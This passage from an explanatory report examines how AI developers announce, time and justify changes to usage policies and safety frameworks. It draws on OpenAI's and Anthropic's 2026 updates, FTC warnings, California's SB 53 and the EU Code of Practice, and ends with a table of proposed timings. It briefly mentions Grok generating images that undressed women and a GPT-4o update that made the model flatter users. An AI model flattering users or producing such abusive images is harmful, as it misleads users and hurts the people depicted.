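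On 29 October, anyone who wanted to check the betting company's false post had only the new policy text and a changelog entry that mentioned neither medicine nor law. If OpenAI had added a sentence saying that the rule on licensed advice was an old one and that ChatGPT would answer as before, journalists could have quoted it in the first hour. OpenAI was not responsible for the post, and an explanation might not have stopped the rumour.

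The two companies' 2026 updates were easier to follow. OpenAI posted its changes on 21 October, 30 days before they took effect. It listed them on a help page and kept the old version in force until then. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) linked to the old version so that people could compare the two. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reported the new approval rule accurately the next day, including the distinction, drawn from OpenAI's own text, that an app does not need approval merely because it uses a model for its own features.

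Anthropic announced its update 35 days before it took effect and gave reasons for each section. The update combined rules on fake accounts and fabricated news sites in a new section, much as OpenAI had merged its documents a year earlier. But Anthropic told readers that the policy "already prohibited this activity" and named the four older sections that had contained the rules.

### Whether people read the terms

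All this assumes that people read what a developer publishes. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students in the United States to sign up for a fictitious social network called NameDrop. The students could join without opening the privacy policy, and 74% did. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that would take about half an hour to read.

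Everyone then saw the terms of service, which would take 15 to 17 minutes to read. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 93% agreed to them. The researchers had planted clauses in the terms that let NameDrop share data with employers and the NSA and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses.

The experiment tested students joining a free service, so it is a poor guide to how a bank's lawyers would review a supplier. It also tested what people do when they sign up, not whether they read about later changes, and a short email about one new rule is easier to read than a full set of terms. Even so, a developer can hardly assume that users know about a change because it posted a new document and they kept using the product.

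Reaching users is harder still if they have to sign up for notices. OpenAI offers to email usage policy changes to people who fill in a form, so the notices go mainly to those who already follow the subject. Anthropic has committed to emailing its customers, which should reach more of them, though many will presumably delete the message.

Notice is still useful when few people read it, because those few can tell others. A company's compliance officer can warn its programmers, and a journalist can report that a ban has disappeared. But the October 2025 rumour shows that their mistakes spread just as easily. A developer should therefore write its summary mainly for them, with the old and new wording side by side. Ordinary users need a much shorter explanation when the rule affects them. A person whose request Claude has just blocked is more likely to read two lines about the reason than an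 email from the month before.

### What the law requires

American law on quiet changes to terms mostly concerns data. On 13 February 2024, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, published a warning to AI companies that might want to train models on data collected under stricter promises. The staff wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive to adopt looser data practices and tell customers only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms of service or privacy policy.

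The warning rested on earlier cases. About twenty years before, the agency had charged Gateway Learning, the maker of Hooked on Phonics, with changing its privacy policy to let it share customers' data without telling them or getting their consent. In 2023 it brought a similar complaint against a genetic testing company. According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2024), the FTC's position means that a company needs customers' active consent for a material change that applies to data it already holds. If the company has promised to tell customers about material changes, the firm added, failing to do so is deceptive in itself.

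The first rule does not transfer easily to usage policies, because a new usage rule normally applies only to what people do from then on, while a new privacy policy can affect information they provided years ago. The second might transfer, because it depends on the company breaking its word. A developer that promised to email customers about new usage rules and then changed the rules without telling them could have a similar problem, though the FTC's post did not discuss that case.

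The FTC has also become less strict with AI companies. It set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, took this as a sign that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before calling a practice unfair. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan’s Thoughts on AI* reported that the agency had removed at least three other AI posts from the same period. The ban on unfair and deceptive practices is still law, but the FTC is probably now less likely to act against a company that changes its terms quietly.

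The rules for safety frameworks are firmer. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026, requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and review it every year. If they make a material change, they have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to check their claims, and notes that it has inspired similar legal frameworks in New York and Illinois.

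The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains a similar duty. A developer of the most capable models must record the date and version number of every update to its framework, and how and why it made the change. It must give the update to the AI Office within five business days. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

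Both sets of rules require an explanation but no advance notice. In California, a developer could weaken its framework on 1 March and not explain the change until 30 March. A late explanation is better than none, but people who object would be arguing about a decision already in effect.

Legal requirements are weaker for changes to usage policies than for changes to safety frameworks. Under SB 53, a developer must list the generally applicable restrictions on a model's use when it releases the model or a substantially modified version. This excludes terms negotiated with one customer, and the developer does not have to justify changes between releases. The EU's AI Act requires developers to include their acceptable use policies in the documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model, but not to give the public reasons for a revision. A large developer would therefore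 have to explain deleting a promise to pause from its SB 53 framework, but not deleting a ban on military use from its usage policy.

This difference makes some sense. Outsiders have few other ways to learn that a safety framework has become weaker. Usage policies change more often and for smaller reasons, and a legal duty to justify each edit would produce a lot of boilerplate. Still, it would be reasonable to extend California's duty to cover the removal of the few usage rules that protect outsiders, such as bans on military use.

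### When to be quick and when to wait

Speed is most important when people are being hurt. While X let Grok generate images undressing women in public replies, each day spent perfecting an announcement would have meant more victims. Advance notice can also give attackers time to exploit a gap before the company closes it. If a company says nothing, others give their own account of events, as Kalshi did.

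Taking care over a change matters more when a mistake would be hard to reverse or when the people affected have had no say. A business may need weeks to rebuild a product around a new ban. Critics of OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon improved it, but only after it was made, when OpenAI could no longer change the text alone. Waiting also gives the developer time to find out whether its staff disagree about what a clause means.

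Most of the conflict disappears if a developer handles the announcement, the notice and the explanation separately. It can switch off a dangerous function within the hour, state the reason in two sentences, and publish a full account once it understands what happened. OpenAI did roughly this with the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, and its second explanation was longer and better.

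Advance notice is useful even when a developer loosens a rule and no customer loses anything, because the people the rule protected may want to object. They can do so effectively only before the developer has signed customers who rely on the change. A month's notice also delays useful work by a month, which seems acceptable when the rule is a ban on military use but excessive when it stops a charity from writing advice for drug users.

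Contract exceptions are the hardest to handle openly. OpenAI's current policy states that the company may grant "case-by-case exceptions" to specific partners, and that each applies only to the approved partner and use. Meta's Llama policy included no such warning. But OpenAI's policy does not list who has an exception. OpenAI could name the ordinary customers that have one, and for classified work it could publish the wording of the exception without the details of the project.

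No law sets the timings below. They are based on the cases above and on the 30 to 35 days' notice that OpenAI and Anthropic gave in autumn 2026.

| Type of change | Announcement | Notice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency restriction | The same day | None | A brief reason at once, and a full account when the developer understands the cause |
| Tightening | As soon as the text is final | About 30 days, or less if people are being harmed | With the announcement: which uses are newly forbidden, and why |
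| Loosening | Before it takes effect | About 30 days if the old rule protected outsiders, otherwise little or none | With the announcement: the exact ban removed, and who asked for the change |
| Contract exception | Before signing if possible, otherwise on the day | Enough for independent critics to read the main clauses | With the announcement: the wording of the exception, and a pointer to it in the public policy |
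| Rewording | The same day | None | With the announcement: a statement that permitted uses are the same, with the old and new text side by side |
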